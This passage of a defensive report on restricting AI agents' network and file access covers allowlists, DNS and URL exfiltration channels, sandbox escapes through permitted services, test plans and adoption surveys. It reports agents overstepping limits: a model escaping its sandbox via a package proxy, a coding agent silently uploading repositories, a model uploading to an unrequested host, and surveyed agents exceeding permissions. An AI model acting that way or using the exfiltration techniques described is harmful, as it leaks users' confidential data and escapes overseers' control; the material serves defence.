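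For object stores, Tuttle recommends permitting a single bucket (a customer's named storage area) instead of a whole cloud network. A hostname rule can do this only if the bucket has its own hostname. If all buckets share one hostname and the bucket's name comes later in the address, the rule permits every customer's bucket.

Even a rule that allows only one bucket's hostname depends on the provider rejecting domain fronting, described earlier. Vercel's firewall can block domain fronting for chosen domains. It decrypts each request and overwrites the Host header, which names the site, with the permitted hostname, regardless of what the code wrote.

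The same questions apply to published sample policies. Coder's *Agent Firewall*, the documentation for a product that filters agents' traffic, includes a five-domain allowlist for running Claude Code. One entry permits every subdomain of `sentry.io`, an error-tracking service, so that Claude Code can send error reports to Anthropic. But any developer can open a Sentry account and receive reports, so the entry also permits traffic to strangers' accounts. Coder marks the entry as recommended, not required, and a company with confidential documents could reasonably drop it.

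In the document assistant's own policy, `www.legislation.gov.uk` passes easily because the site publishes statutes and doesn't store files for the public. But the wildcard for the company's public sites, `*.acme.example`, could cover a customer forum, where strangers have accounts and anyone can post. The developers should replace the wildcard with the few sites that employees ask about.

Approved tools and domains can also change. Anthropic warns that a remote tool, such as an MCP server hosted by another company, can behave differently at any time after approval. It advises customers to treat unreviewed remote tools as untrusted and test them first with fake data. Ordinary web services also add features, so a domain that accepted no uploads last year may accept them now.

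### Why permitting only GET doesn't stop disclosure

A GET request retrieves a page, but the sender chooses the URL and can put data in it. PromptArmor gives the example of `docs.google.com`, which many companies permit for their own documents. The same domain hosts Google Forms, and a link to a form can include the answers, so a GET request can pass data to the form's owner.

The amount isn't necessarily small. If each address holds 2,000 characters of data, a contract of 60,000 characters needs 30 requests. Even a rule that permits only a fixed set of pages leaves a narrow channel, because the choice of page is itself information:

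bits per request = log₂(number of permitted pages)

With 256 permitted pages, the choice of page in each request can convey 8 bits, or about one character. A 12-character password would take 12 requests, while the contract would take 60,000, which should be easy to notice.

An attacker benefits from these requests only if they can observe them. The operator of a permitted site can read its logs, and some sites also show their users how often people open a page or submit a form. A GET-only rule is therefore reasonable protection for a statute site that only its publisher controls, but weak protection for a site where strangers create the pages.

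Rules that also cover the URL path are stricter. Coder, for example, can allow certain methods on certain paths of one domain. Such rules require decryption and some knowledge of the service. Git normally sends POST requests even when it downloads a repository, so a GET-only rule would stop a coding agent from cloning one.

Logs can reveal some leaks that the rules permit. Coder's audit log records each request's method, full address and matching rule, so an administrator could search for unusually long addresses or a burst of similar ones. The requests in such a leak would all be marked "allow", so a search for refused requests would miss them.

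### Name lookups that carry data

If a DNS server can't answer a lookup itself, it passes the lookup on until the question reaches the server that the domain's owner runs. An attacker who owns a domain can receive data inside a name that a program looks up, and can send instructions back in the reply. The program doesn't have to connect to the attacker's site, so an HTTP proxy has no request to block.

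A full hostname can have at most about 253 characters. A password fits into one lookup, and a long contract needs several hundred.

*Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) reports this weakness in a network mode of AWS's AgentCore that was supposed to isolate code. Lookups from the sandbox reached the researchers' own DNS server, and data could travel in both directions. Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks security research team that ran the test, says AWS then updated its guide to say that the mode provides limited external network access. AgentCore runs on servers, so this finding applies to the document assistant more directly than most results from coding agents.

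Restricting which DNS server a program may use doesn't stop data from leaving in DNS queries, because that server still forwards them. The firewall and Kubernetes rules shown earlier have this gap, since both permit lookups through the company's own DNS server.

The remedy is to let only the proxy look up hostnames. A program that sends a CONNECT request already gives the proxy a hostname, so it doesn't need DNS. Coder's firewall gives the sandbox a dummy DNS server by default. An administrator can switch to the real one, but Coder warns that this lets data leave through DNS. The safer default is fairly recent. Willison's *httpjail* quotes a Coder developer on that experimental tool, which permitted all DNS traffic by default in 2025.

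| Arrangement | Names that sandboxed code can look up |
|---|---|
| Firewall or Kubernetes rule that permits a DNS server | Any |
| Vercel, with permitted address ranges but no domains | Any |
| Vercel, with permitted domains and no address ranges | Those domains |
| Coder's default | None outside the sandbox |
| bubblewrap job with no network | None |

Vercel warns that a policy permitting only the company's private network still leaves DNS unrestricted, so the Vercel row with address ranges can be less strict than it looks.

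The proxy must also check the allowlist before it looks up a hostname. If it looks up the name first, perhaps to see whether the address is internal, the lookup may carry the data out before the proxy refuses the connection. A proxy that permits every public site can't avoid this, which is another reason not to give `run_python` access to one.

DNS normally uses UDP, a simpler alternative to TCP, and other UDP traffic can also bypass an HTTP proxy. Docker blocks raw TCP and UDP connections from its sandboxes, so outside traffic has to use the proxy. Coder offers a Landlock-based variant for machines that don't permit network namespaces, but this variant can't control UDP. Coder rates the variant's resistance to bypass as medium, compared with strong for the default version. The default is the better choice on a server where the developers control the configuration.

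### When the way out is a flaw in a permitted service

*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape and leak data* (Smalley, October 2026) reported a filtering flaw in Vercel Sandbox that could let data out through an approved server. At the time, the flaw had no patch and there were no known attacks. According to InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026), the break-in at Hugging Face began when an OpenAI model under test left its sandbox through a package proxy on the allowlist.

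Fortune (2026) reports that the package proxy's maker has since fixed the flaw, but the problem is broader than one product. OpenAI (2026) had limited the sandbox's network access to installing packages through that proxy, and an allowlist can hardly be shorter. Abeles argues in *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* that a program that can take over an allowed destination can also reach whatever that destination can. Here, the proxy had a route to the internet that the sandbox lacked. A private network wouldn't have helped by itself, because the proxy was inside the trusted network.

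Abeles, who works at GitLab, recommends four measures:

- Block the parts of the service that the sandbox never needs, such as its administration pages.
- Limit the service's own outgoing connections to the registries it serves.
- Monitor it for unusual traffic, such as long connections or repeated requests for packages that don't exist.
- Protect any internal service that untrusted code can reach as carefully as one exposed to the internet.

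Limiting the service's own connections is probably the most useful of these, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the attack. The audit then also has to cover what the permitted service can itself reach. In the document assistant, the page-fetching service needs the internet but should have no route to the customer database, while the customer lookup service needs the database but should have no route to the internet. An attacker who took over one of them would then lack either the data or a way to send it out.

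`run_python` doesn't need a package proxy if its packages are installed before a job starts, but a coding agent that has to try new packages does, so its proxy should have the stricter controls.

### Harm that needs no exit

Some attacks do harm without sending data anywhere new. If the calendar server's credential permits changes, a hidden sentence in a PDF could make the agent cancel an executive's meetings. The egress proxy would let those requests through because they go to the right service with the right credential. Anthropic notes that a company can use an agent far more widely if the agent has read-only access to a database than if it can write to the live one.

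When a tool has to write data, its developers can limit the damage and make it reversible. They could let the calendar server change only one meeting per question, and choose a calendar service that keeps deleted entries for a few weeks. For a customer database, the tool could submit proposed changes to a separate program, which rejects impossible values and applies the rest. None of these measures catches a plausible but false value, such as a renewal date one month too late.

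Files inside the workspace are also at risk. Anthropic says a compromised Claude could damage anything in the folder a user connects to Cowork. The document assistant's tools get read-only copies of contracts, but the main application can write to the whole uploads folder. Backups should therefore belong to an account the application can't use. People will usually notice a deleted contract but may miss a changed clause, so the developers could also record a checksum (a short value computed from a file's contents) of each original and check the file against it later.

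A third kind of harm begins after the job has finished, when a person or program trusts its output. InfoQ reports several attacks in which a coding agent stayed inside its sandbox but changed files or settings that trusted software outside it later used. The Cloud Security Alliance calls this a "trust handoff" flaw. The missing settings file in Claude Code, described earlier, is one example.

When the application runs on a server, the trusted software that opens its files may be on an employee's laptop. A spreadsheet from `run_python` can contain active formulas or macros, and the employee opens it outside the server's sandbox. The application can reduce this risk by accepting only simple formats from the job, such as PNG images for charts and plain text for tables. If employees want working spreadsheets, the main application can build them from plain values with its own code.

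The answer on the screen can leak data as well. If the chat page displays images from other websites, a hijacked model can put an image in its answer whose address contains part of a contract. The employee's browser requests the image as soon as the answer appears, and that request doesn't pass through the server's egress proxy. Rehberger describes leaks through rendered links as common. The chat page should load images only from the company's own hosts. Developers can enforce this with a Content Security Policy, a header that lists the sites a page may load material from. Links should stay inactive until the employee clicks them, and the page should show their full addresses.

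Another model may also read the output. Anthropic warns that applications may trust a helper agent's report more than a raw web page because the report came from their own system. An instruction hidden in the page can carry over into the report, so the second model needs the same restrictions as the first.

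## What do the restrictions cost, and how is a policy built and tested?

Removing a domain from an allowlist removes one route for leaking data, but it may also break something an employee needs. The best measurements of this lost functionality come from coding agents, which install software and contact many hosts. A document assistant with a few known jobs should lose much less.

### How much work the restrictions prevent

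In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks under three policies. The open policy gave the agent administrator rights and an unrestricted network. The second removed only the administrator rights. The strictest also limited the network to a fixed allowlist and made the disk read-only outside a small workspace. Compared with the open policy, the strictest lowered each agent's success rate by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised each agent's cost by 16% to 167%.

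The strictest policy made seven of the tasks impossible by forbidding something they required. These tasks could account for at most 7.9 points of any agent's loss. In most of the other extra failures, the agent ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer. Agents were not warned about the restrictions and discovered them only through errors, so a system prompt that lists the permitted hosts might prevent some of the wasted effort.

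The results for two of the agents suggest that network and file restrictions weren't the main cause:

| Agent | Open | No administrator rights | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |

Removing administrator rights caused most of Luna's loss. Grok did slightly better under the strictest policy than under the middle one, probably by chance. Testing in this order may understate the effect of the network rules, though, because a task that needed both administrator rights and an open network would already have failed under the middle policy.

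Cutting off the network altogether interferes more with agents' work. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted attacks in 23 coding tasks and compared agents with their built-in protections on and off. Network isolation, which in Codex meant no network access for commands, reduced attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also reduced task completion by 24.5 points.

Every task in that benchmark contained an attack, but most real tasks don't. If one task in 1,000 did and the other figures stayed the same, isolation would prevent about 0.56 successful attacks per 1,000 tasks and cause 245 tasks to fail. It would then be worth having only if a successful attack did over 400 times as much harm as a failed task, which could well be true for a company with confidential contracts. An allowlist fitted to the work is worth building because it should keep most of the protection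 and cause far fewer tasks to fail.

### Breakage, and the temptation to switch things off

Many faults have both a narrow fix and a broad one. The table draws partly on Anthropic's troubleshooting advice for Claude Code.

| What breaks | Cause | Narrow fix | Broad fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package installation | The registry, or a host it redirects to, isn't listed | Install during setup | Open the whole internet |
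| Database driver | It ignores the proxy settings | Permit one address and port | Run the program outside the sandbox |
| `git merge` | It must replace a file the sandbox protects | Run that command by hand | Turn off filesystem isolation |
| `gh`, `terraform` and similar tools on macOS | They fail to verify certificates | Exempt that one tool | Turn off the sandbox |

Even the narrow fix in the last row gives the tool the user's full access and stored credentials. The broad fixes are tempting because they are quick and prevent similar faults later. Nobody notices the lost protection until an attack. Companies can reduce the temptation by naming someone who can approve a new host the same day, and by giving every exception an expiry date.

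Upkeep is harder to measure. Services move to new hosts and libraries start downloading from new places, and when the policy blocks these connections, the failure can look like an ordinary outage. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* attributes the problem to forgotten DNS rules when a new egress policy breaks everything, and notes that the symptom is a timeout, which doesn't point to DNS. The document assistant avoids this fault if its proxy does all the DNS lookups.

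### What the 84% reduction in prompts shows

Sandboxing can also save people work. Anthropic reported that it cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because commands inside the sandbox could run without the user's approval.

The figure measures interruptions and does not directly measure attacks. Turning off every prompt without adding a sandbox would have cut interruptions by 100%, but Zhu and colleagues found that letting agents skip confirmations raised attack success from 29.2% to 95.6%. Fewer prompts are an improvement only if the sandbox limits the harm from commands that people no longer review. Claude Code's sandbox limits some of that harm, but by default it still lets commands read credential files.

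Fewer prompts may bring an indirect gain if people read the remaining ones more carefully, since approval fatigue was part of the original problem. The 84% figure doesn't measure that either. Anthropic's October 2025 announcement said that sandboxing fully isolates even a successful prompt injection. The company's current documentation says the sandbox reduces risk but "is not a complete isolation boundary".

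Employees who use the document assistant never approved individual commands, so they wouldn't notice a reduction in approval requests. Its developers benefit in a different way, because they can run jobs overnight unattended.

### Observing before enforcing

Developers who write an allowlist from memory will probably forget a host that some library needs. A more reliable method is to run the application on realistic tasks, record which hosts it connects to, and write the rules from that record.

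Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building and hosting agents, added support for this in September 2026 as a preview not intended for production. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) demonstrates it with an invoice agent that needs a finance service and a vendor service.

1. The developer writes a policy that permits those two exact hostnames and denies everything else.
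2. In Audit mode, the developer runs the agent in a test environment and observes its calls.
3. After correcting the list, the developer switches the policy to Enforced mode.
4. The developer tests one permitted host and one deliberately unlisted host.

The sample policy sets the default action to `Deny` even in Audit mode, but only Enforced mode blocks the agent's calls. A reviewer who reads only the default action could easily think the agent is already confined. Enforced mode still leaves open the connections that Foundry itself needs.

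A policy has no effect until someone attaches it to the agent. Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent* warns that an agent runs without a guardrail if its definition omits the guardrail setting, and shows how to query the deployed version to check. That page is about content filters, but Foundry stores egress rules in the same kind of policy, so the same check is worthwhile for them.

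For the document assistant, a week's recording might look like this:

| Destination | Requested by | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `www.legislation.gov.uk` | `fetch_url` | Permit for `fetch_url` |
| `api.model-provider.example` | Main application | Permit for the main application |
| `pypi.org` | Start-up script | Permit during setup only |
| `stats.pdf-library.example` | `read_file` | Turn off the library's usage reports and leave the host out |
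| `collector.example` | `fetch_url`, after opening a supplier's PDF | Leave out and investigate |

The last two rows show why a person has to review the list. A recording includes every connection the application made, including those it didn't need. Roy and Narang, in *AI Agent Governance*, describe a researcher who intercepted the traffic of Grok Build, a coding agent, and found that it was uploading the whole repository in the background. About 5.1 GiB had left the machine before the capture stopped. An allowlist generated automatically from that capture would have permitted the uploads, which ended in July 2026.

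Models can also invent destinations. InsiderLLM reports that Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba storage address that nobody had mentioned. Cohere, an AI company, was testing the model in a sandbox with no route out, so the upload failed. Cohere couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. In another project, an agent fetched 11 made-up addresses, and one request contained a fragment of the file the agent was working on. An allowlist blocks such requests whatever their cause, as long as nobody copies the invented host into it.

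An observing mode blocks nothing, so a successful attack during the recording can steal real data. Developers should therefore use made-up documents and test credentials. A short recording will miss rare jobs, such as an annual report, so developers should expect to add a few hosts to the policy later.

Later policy changes can be checked without another unprotected run. AI Agent Assembly, a tool for applying policies to agents, can replay logged requests through a new policy and report the resulting decisions. A replay can't show what the agent would have done next after a refusal, so a trial with the rules enforced is still necessary.

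A policy should remove access to destinations needed only for setup before the application reads any untrusted text. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes a bubblewrap sandbox that installs packages through a proxy limited to trusted registries, then kills every setup process and removes the network. Any setup process left running would keep the old network access.

### Testing whether a permission is needed

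A host can pass review and still be unnecessary. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a permission is needed by removing it and checking whether the agent can still finish the task. It targets the rule files that coding agents read in a project, where an attacker can hide instructions.

In the Aletheia example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function, but the rule file contains an instruction to upload an archive to an outside host first. A language model translates the upload instruction into three permissions: to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the host. Aletheia runs the task once with all three permissions and once with each removed, for a total of four runs (*n* + 1 for *n* permissions). Each run starts from the same project and unchanged rule file.

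Aletheia calls a permission unnecessary for the task if three conditions hold:

- The result passes the tests when the agent has every permission.
- The result also passes without this one.
- Removing it really reduced what the agent could reach.

The last condition excludes overlapping rules. If another rule permits reading the whole folder, removing the permission to read one file in it has no effect, so a successful run isn't evidence that the application can work without that file.

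Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rule files in the evaluation and 3 of 85 harmless ones. On the harmless files, a test took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. Every test used the same renaming task and one model, GPT-5.5. Renaming a function requires little beyond editing the code, so an upload stands out as unnecessary. The false-alarm rate could change on tasks with more varied needs.

The document assistant's developers could use the same method by removing one allowlist entry at a time and rerunning a fixed set of employees' questions. If everything still works, either the entry is unnecessary or the set lacks a question that needs it. A failure may come from an unrelated mistake by the model, so each run needs repeating. The developers should also rerun the questions after removing several entries together, because two hosts may supply the same data, in which case the assistant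 can do without either one but not both.

### Controls that fail without an error

If an allowlist is too strict, an employee soon complains. If a sandbox isn't running at all, everything works and nobody complains.

Claude Code's default of running commands unprotected when its sandbox can't start is an example. On Linux, according to Anthropic, a missing copy of bubblewrap or socat is enough to trigger it, unless the `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit instead:

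```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The last line turns off retries outside the sandbox. If an administrator puts these values in the organisation's managed settings, developers can't override them. The sandbox doesn't support native Windows, so Claude Code won't start there with `failIfUnavailable` on. The document assistant's launcher must likewise fail the job if bubblewrap doesn't start, rather than run the script in Python without the sandbox.

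A control can also start normally but have no effect. In InsiderLLM's November 2026 tests, a systemd service still had full network access. A single attempted connection revealed the fault, which reading the service's configuration would not have done.

Some systems test their restrictions every time they run. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a training system in which each sandbox tries to connect to three cloud metadata addresses at startup, and the run stops if any of them responds. Davidovich and colleagues likewise confirmed that every restriction was active before each run.

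The test has to follow the same route as the traffic it represents. In Claude Code, a command the user types at the shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so Anthropic advises asking Claude to run the test command.

A model's refusal doesn't count as a pass either. Wiggers (2026), in *Five Questions, Five Drills*, asked an agent on Foundry to open a salary file it had no right to read, and the model declined. Wiggers then tried to read the file directly, and the storage service returned a 403. Only the 403 shows that the restriction works, since another prompt might have persuaded the model to try.

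### A test plan for the document assistant

The company needs an outside test site that it owns but hasn't put on the allowlist, a harmless internal test server, and a decoy file in the payroll folder. The tests assume that each tool runs in its own process, as in the earlier designs.

| Test | Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted host | `fetch_url` opens a statute on `www.legislation.gov.uk` | The page arrives |
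| Forbidden host | `fetch_url` opens the outside test site | 403 from the proxy |
| Internal address | `fetch_url` opens a listed test name that resolves to the internal test server | The proxy refuses after the lookup |
| Direct connection | Code in `fetch_url`'s process connects to the test site's IP address without the proxy | Unreachable or timed out, with nothing in the site's log |
| Name lookup | `run_python` looks up a new name under the company's test domain | The lookup fails, and the domain's DNS server receives no query |
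| Forbidden read | `read_file` opens the payroll decoy | File not found |
| Forbidden write | `run_python` changes a contract in `/in` | Read-only error |
| Missing dependency | On a test server, someone renames the bubblewrap program and starts a job | The job stops with an error before any Python runs |

A test that expects failure will also pass if the test site is down or the decoy has the wrong name. So each such test needs a matching attempt that should succeed, such as opening the test site from an ordinary computer.

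The launcher can run a shorter version inside every `run_python` sandbox before the model's code starts:

```python
import socket

def succeeds(attempt):
    try:
        attempt()
        return True
    except OSError:
        return False

forbidden = {
    "connection": lambda: socket.create_connection(("203.0.113.10", 443), 5),
    "lookup": lambda: socket.getaddrinfo("job4182.probe.acme.example", 443),
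    "read": lambda: open("/data/payroll/decoy.csv"),
    "write": lambda: open("/in/contract.pdf", "a"),
}
reached = [name for name, attempt in forbidden.items() if succeeds(attempt)]
if reached:
    raise SystemExit(f"Sandbox is open: {reached}")
```

The address stands for the outside test site. The launcher must not start the model's code unless this script exits normally. The full plan should run after every change to the policy, the operating system or the sandbox software.

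Revoking access needs its own test because the change may not take effect immediately. When Wiggers removed an agent's permission to read some stored files, reads kept succeeding for 60 seconds, and Microsoft says such changes can take up to ten minutes. To stop an agent immediately, an administrator needs a way to block its requests in transit, such as a proxy rule that refuses everything from that job.

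### What to log

The logs should let an administrator reconstruct a job without relying on anything the job wrote about itself.

| Component | What to record |
|---|---|
| Main application | Employee, job number, documents copied in, tool calls, model cost |
| Launcher | Sandbox settings, policy version, result of the startup test |
| Proxy | Job, tool, hostname, resolved address, decision, matching rule, bytes sent and received |
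| Firewall and DNS server | Refused connections and every lookup, with the process or container responsible |
| Credential broker | Which credential it used, for which job and which host |

Recording the number of bytes sent is easy to overlook, but it would have exposed an upload like Grok Build's even if the destination was permitted. A sudden rise in model cost per job may mean that a rule has broken something, because agents blocked by a policy tend to keep trying.

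Employees will often ask for unlisted sites, and a weekly count of these refusals, without alerts, is enough to show which sites to consider adding. A failed startup test or a direct connection attempt from `fetch_url` should alert someone immediately, because neither should happen in normal use.

Logs can also leak data, since full web addresses and tool arguments may contain text from contracts. The proxy can record hostnames by default and full addresses only where an investigation is likely to need them. Logs should not contain passwords or tokens, and the assistant's own accounts should be able to add entries but not read or delete them.

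## Which measures do practitioners adopt?

A company can test its own sandbox with a few commands, but it is much harder to find out how many other companies have one. Source code and documentation show a product's default behaviour, and settings files show what some users changed. Surveys record what employees believe about their organisation or are willing to disclose.

The evidence is best for coding agents and thinnest for server applications such as the document assistant.

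### What products ship

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agents. Ten are coding agents, and the other, OpenClaw, is a personal assistant that hands coding work to other programs. The researchers used releases from mid-2026, except for Claude Code, for which their newest source was from March.

| Sandbox | Agents |
|---|---|
| Built in for Linux, macOS and Windows | Codex, Gemini CLI |
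| Optional | Claude Code |
| Containers or similar environments that the user selects | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent |
| Containers or remote machines, but nothing when commands run locally | Hermes |
| None built in | Aider, Mistral Vibe, OpenClaw, OpenCode, Pi |

The newer edition of the study doesn't support a link between a program's size and whether it has a sandbox. An earlier edition suggested one, because its two largest programs were also the two with sandboxes on all three systems. In the newer edition, Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code and OpenCode about 578,000, yet neither has any operating-system isolation of its own. Hermes instead scans files and tool descriptions for injected instructions, and blocks a short list of destructive commands even when the user has turned off approvals. OpenCode analyses the structure of each command before deciding whether to ask the user. These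 checks are part of the agent's own code, so they have the same weakness as an in-library filter.

Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox, arguing in the documentation that a partial one inside the agent's process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Its tools run with all of the user's permissions, but users who want isolation can add an extension that uses Anthropic's sandbox software or a small virtual machine.

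A user who knows only that Claude Code's sandbox is on could easily assume, wrongly, that it covers the built-in file tools. But a partial sandbox can still be useful against particular attacks if its documentation is clear about the gaps. Leaving out the sandbox protects users only if they notice its absence and add something better.

A sandbox's default settings matter as much as having a sandbox, because many users never change them. The next table combines Barbaste and colleagues' findings with the vendors' 2026 documentation. "User's access" means whatever the user's own account can reach.

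| Product | Outgoing network | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on a user's computer | Off for commands | Files across the computer | The workspace, including `/tmp` |
| Codex in the cloud | On during setup, then off | The task's own environment | The task's own environment |
| Claude Code, as installed | After approval | User's access | After approval |
| Claude Code, sandbox turned on | Approved hosts, for commands | Nearly the whole computer | The working folder and a temporary folder |
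| Gemini CLI | Hosts in the current mode's policy | Paths in that policy | Paths in that policy |
| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent | Firewall on, with an allowlist | A temporary machine | That machine, and a dedicated branch of the repository |
| OpenCode | Allowed | The project; asks before opening `.env` files or leaving the project | The project; asks before leaving it |
| Pi | User's access | User's access | User's access |
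| LangSmith sandbox | Any public host | The sandbox's own disk | The sandbox's own disk |
| Vercel Sandbox | Any public host | The sandbox's own disk | The sandbox's own disk |

Codex and Copilot have the strictest network defaults. Copilot's firewall is on unless an administrator turns it off, but it doesn't cover MCP servers or setup steps. Restrictions on reading files are rarer. OpenCode prompts the user before it opens some files, but no operating-system rule enforces this.

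The last two rows matter most to a server developer, because a customer who keeps the default settings gets a sandbox that can send data to any public website.

Some agents also limit which credentials a command receives. Before each command, Gemini CLI removes environment variables whose names contain words such as TOKEN, SECRET or KEY, or whose values look like GitHub tokens. This is a deny list, so a password in a variable called `DB_LOGIN` would probably still reach the command. This finding may soon be out of date, because in June 2026 Google ended Gemini CLI's service for consumers and moved them to Antigravity CLI. Its source code is closed, so outsiders can't check it in the same way.

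Companies that use several of these agents can sandbox them all with a separate program. In June 2026, Databricks released Omnigent, which runs other agents, including Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, Hermes and Pi, and puts the same operating-system sandbox around each. A team then has one policy to maintain, and Pi and OpenCode gain a sandbox, which they lack on their own.

Outside coding, researchers usually have to rely on documentation alone. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiled public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It found sandboxing or virtual-machine isolation documented for nine, mostly developer tools and browser agents. Of the 13 enterprise agents, which automate business tasks and most resemble the document assistant, seven had documentation that described options for setting up guardrails but no containment.

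The index counts what companies publish. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, and when they asked the companies for corrections, only four sent substantive comments. A company may well isolate its agents without saying so, particularly if it runs them on its own servers. Nine of 30 is therefore probably an undercount, though some documented sandboxes may work less well than described.

Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* describes a later report that scored 100 agents in the second quarter of 2026. Only 17% of the credit that agents received for their defences rested on independent public evidence, and isolation was among the hardest defences to verify. The vendor's version of a platform could also score very differently from the customer's configuration, so a buyer may approve the vendor's version but end up running a configuration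 with a very different score.

### What users configure

The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories. Each file lists the commands that Claude Code may run without asking, and any that it must ask about or may never run.

| Command that runs without asking | What it can do | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | Search for files, and run other programs on them | 29.0% |
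| `rm` | Delete files | 22.2% |
| `curl` | Download from or upload to any address | 21.3% |
| `git push` | Send code to a remote repository | 19.7% |
| `python` | Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| `node` | Run any JavaScript program | 14.4% |
| `bash` | Run any command | 2.6% |

Only about 200 of the files (1.1%) contained a deny rule. That is a bad sign for Pi's approach, which relies on users to add their own restrictions.

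Many users probably never planned these permissions. When someone keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to add a rule that covers them but may also permit much more. A developer who has approved three downloads from a documentation site can end up permitting `curl` for every address. `find` has an option that starts other programs, so permitting it with any arguments comes close to permitting everything.

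The files record waived prompts but don't show whether a sandbox was running, which greatly affects the risk. Waiving the prompt for `curl` adds little risk in a sandbox with a short allowlist, but without a sandbox it lets a hijacked agent upload any file that the user can read. Anthropic had announced Claude Code's sandbox only three months before UpGuard published, so many of the files may be older than the feature.

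The sample is also unusual because developers normally keep this file out of shared repositories, so UpGuard studied people who published it, by choice or by accident. Companies with strict rules may be missing because their repositories are private. The count would also miss any deny rules that a developer put in a different settings file that applies to every project.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues conducted interviews between June and August 2026 with 18 people who used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, stopping when further interviews produced no new themes. They turned the themes into a survey, which 115 people completed. The questions about permissions went to the 107 who had noticed an agent asking for permission or weren't sure whether they had.

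| Answer | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| More likely to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to grant permission when the scope is clearly bounded | 81.3% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Want finer control over permissions or resources | 56.1% |
| Set limits before the agent starts | 50.5% |
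| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Approve requests by default | 20.6% |

The 82.2% figure measures willingness to grant more permissions inside a sandbox. Someone who has never used one could still be willing, so the figure doesn't show how many people have one. Three interviewees described relying on a controlled environment and said they paid less attention to permission requests there. This is sensible if the environment actually restricts the agent, but it makes a gap in the sandbox more dangerous because users are less likely to notice what gets through.

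The 50.5% figure is the survey's closest measure of adoption, and it combines controls of very different strength. The question covered limits set through configuration, which can be enforced, and through skills, which are instruction files that an agent loads for particular tasks. One interviewee described directories and commands that the agent can't touch, which sounds like enforcement, but the survey doesn't show how many of the other 54 or so respondents meant the same.

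Nearly all respondents were more comfortable with read-only access, and most said they would never let an agent see sensitive data. But by default, Codex and Claude Code can read files across the computer, where many developers keep keys and passwords. So some respondents have probably granted the access they said they would always refuse. They may consider read-only access safe because it can't break anything.

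More control may not help if users have to write the rules themselves. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving approval to a model. When setting standing rules, participants chose "ask me" for most of them, then approved most of the overreach when asked. This is a reason to provide good defaults rather than more settings.

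The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts, social media and online communities, so the respondents may care more about permissions than most developers do. The survey also relied on self-reports. For example, nearly half of the respondents said they read permission requests carefully, but the researchers didn't observe whether they did.

### What organisations report

In early 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security practices, published three surveys it had run about agents. A company that sells security products for agents commissioned each one. In at least two cases, the company also paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The questions tend to concern problems that the sponsor's product addresses, though this doesn't make the answers false.

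Zenity commissioned the largest survey, which collected 445 responses in September and November 2025. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), 53% of organisations reported that agents "occasionally or sometimes" exceed their intended permissions, and only 8% said this never happens. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), quotes Zenity's chief executive calling such violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". That figure appears to include everyone who didn't answer "never", and "routine" is a strong word for something that happens occasionally. The published findings cover what agents did, not whether they had a sandbox or an egress rule, so they show a need for controls but little about how many organisations have adopted them.

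The other two surveys covered the identities that agents use to log in to other systems. Strata, which sells identity software, commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which had more than 285 respondents, according to Strata (2026). Aembit commissioned *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), which drew on 228 responses from January 2026, according to Business Wire. The figures below come from Strata and from Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026). Organisations could give more than one answer.

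| Survey | How agents identify themselves |
|---|---|
| Strata | Static API keys (44%), usernames and passwords (43%), shared service accounts (35%) |
| Aembit | Workload identities (over half), shared or generic service accounts (43%), sometimes a human user's identity (31%) |

A workload identity belongs to a program instead of a person. Many organisations evidently use several methods at once, perhaps because different teams built different agents.

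Small differences in wording can change a survey result. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) bases its headline on 68% of respondents. Security Point Break describes the same 68% as unable to distinguish the two "very clearly", which could include people who can usually tell them apart. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* covers a survey that separated policy from practice. It found that 54.5% of organisations required each agent to have its own identity and enforced the rule, while another 32.2% required it without enforcing it consistently, so a question about policy alone would have produced a figure of 86.7%.

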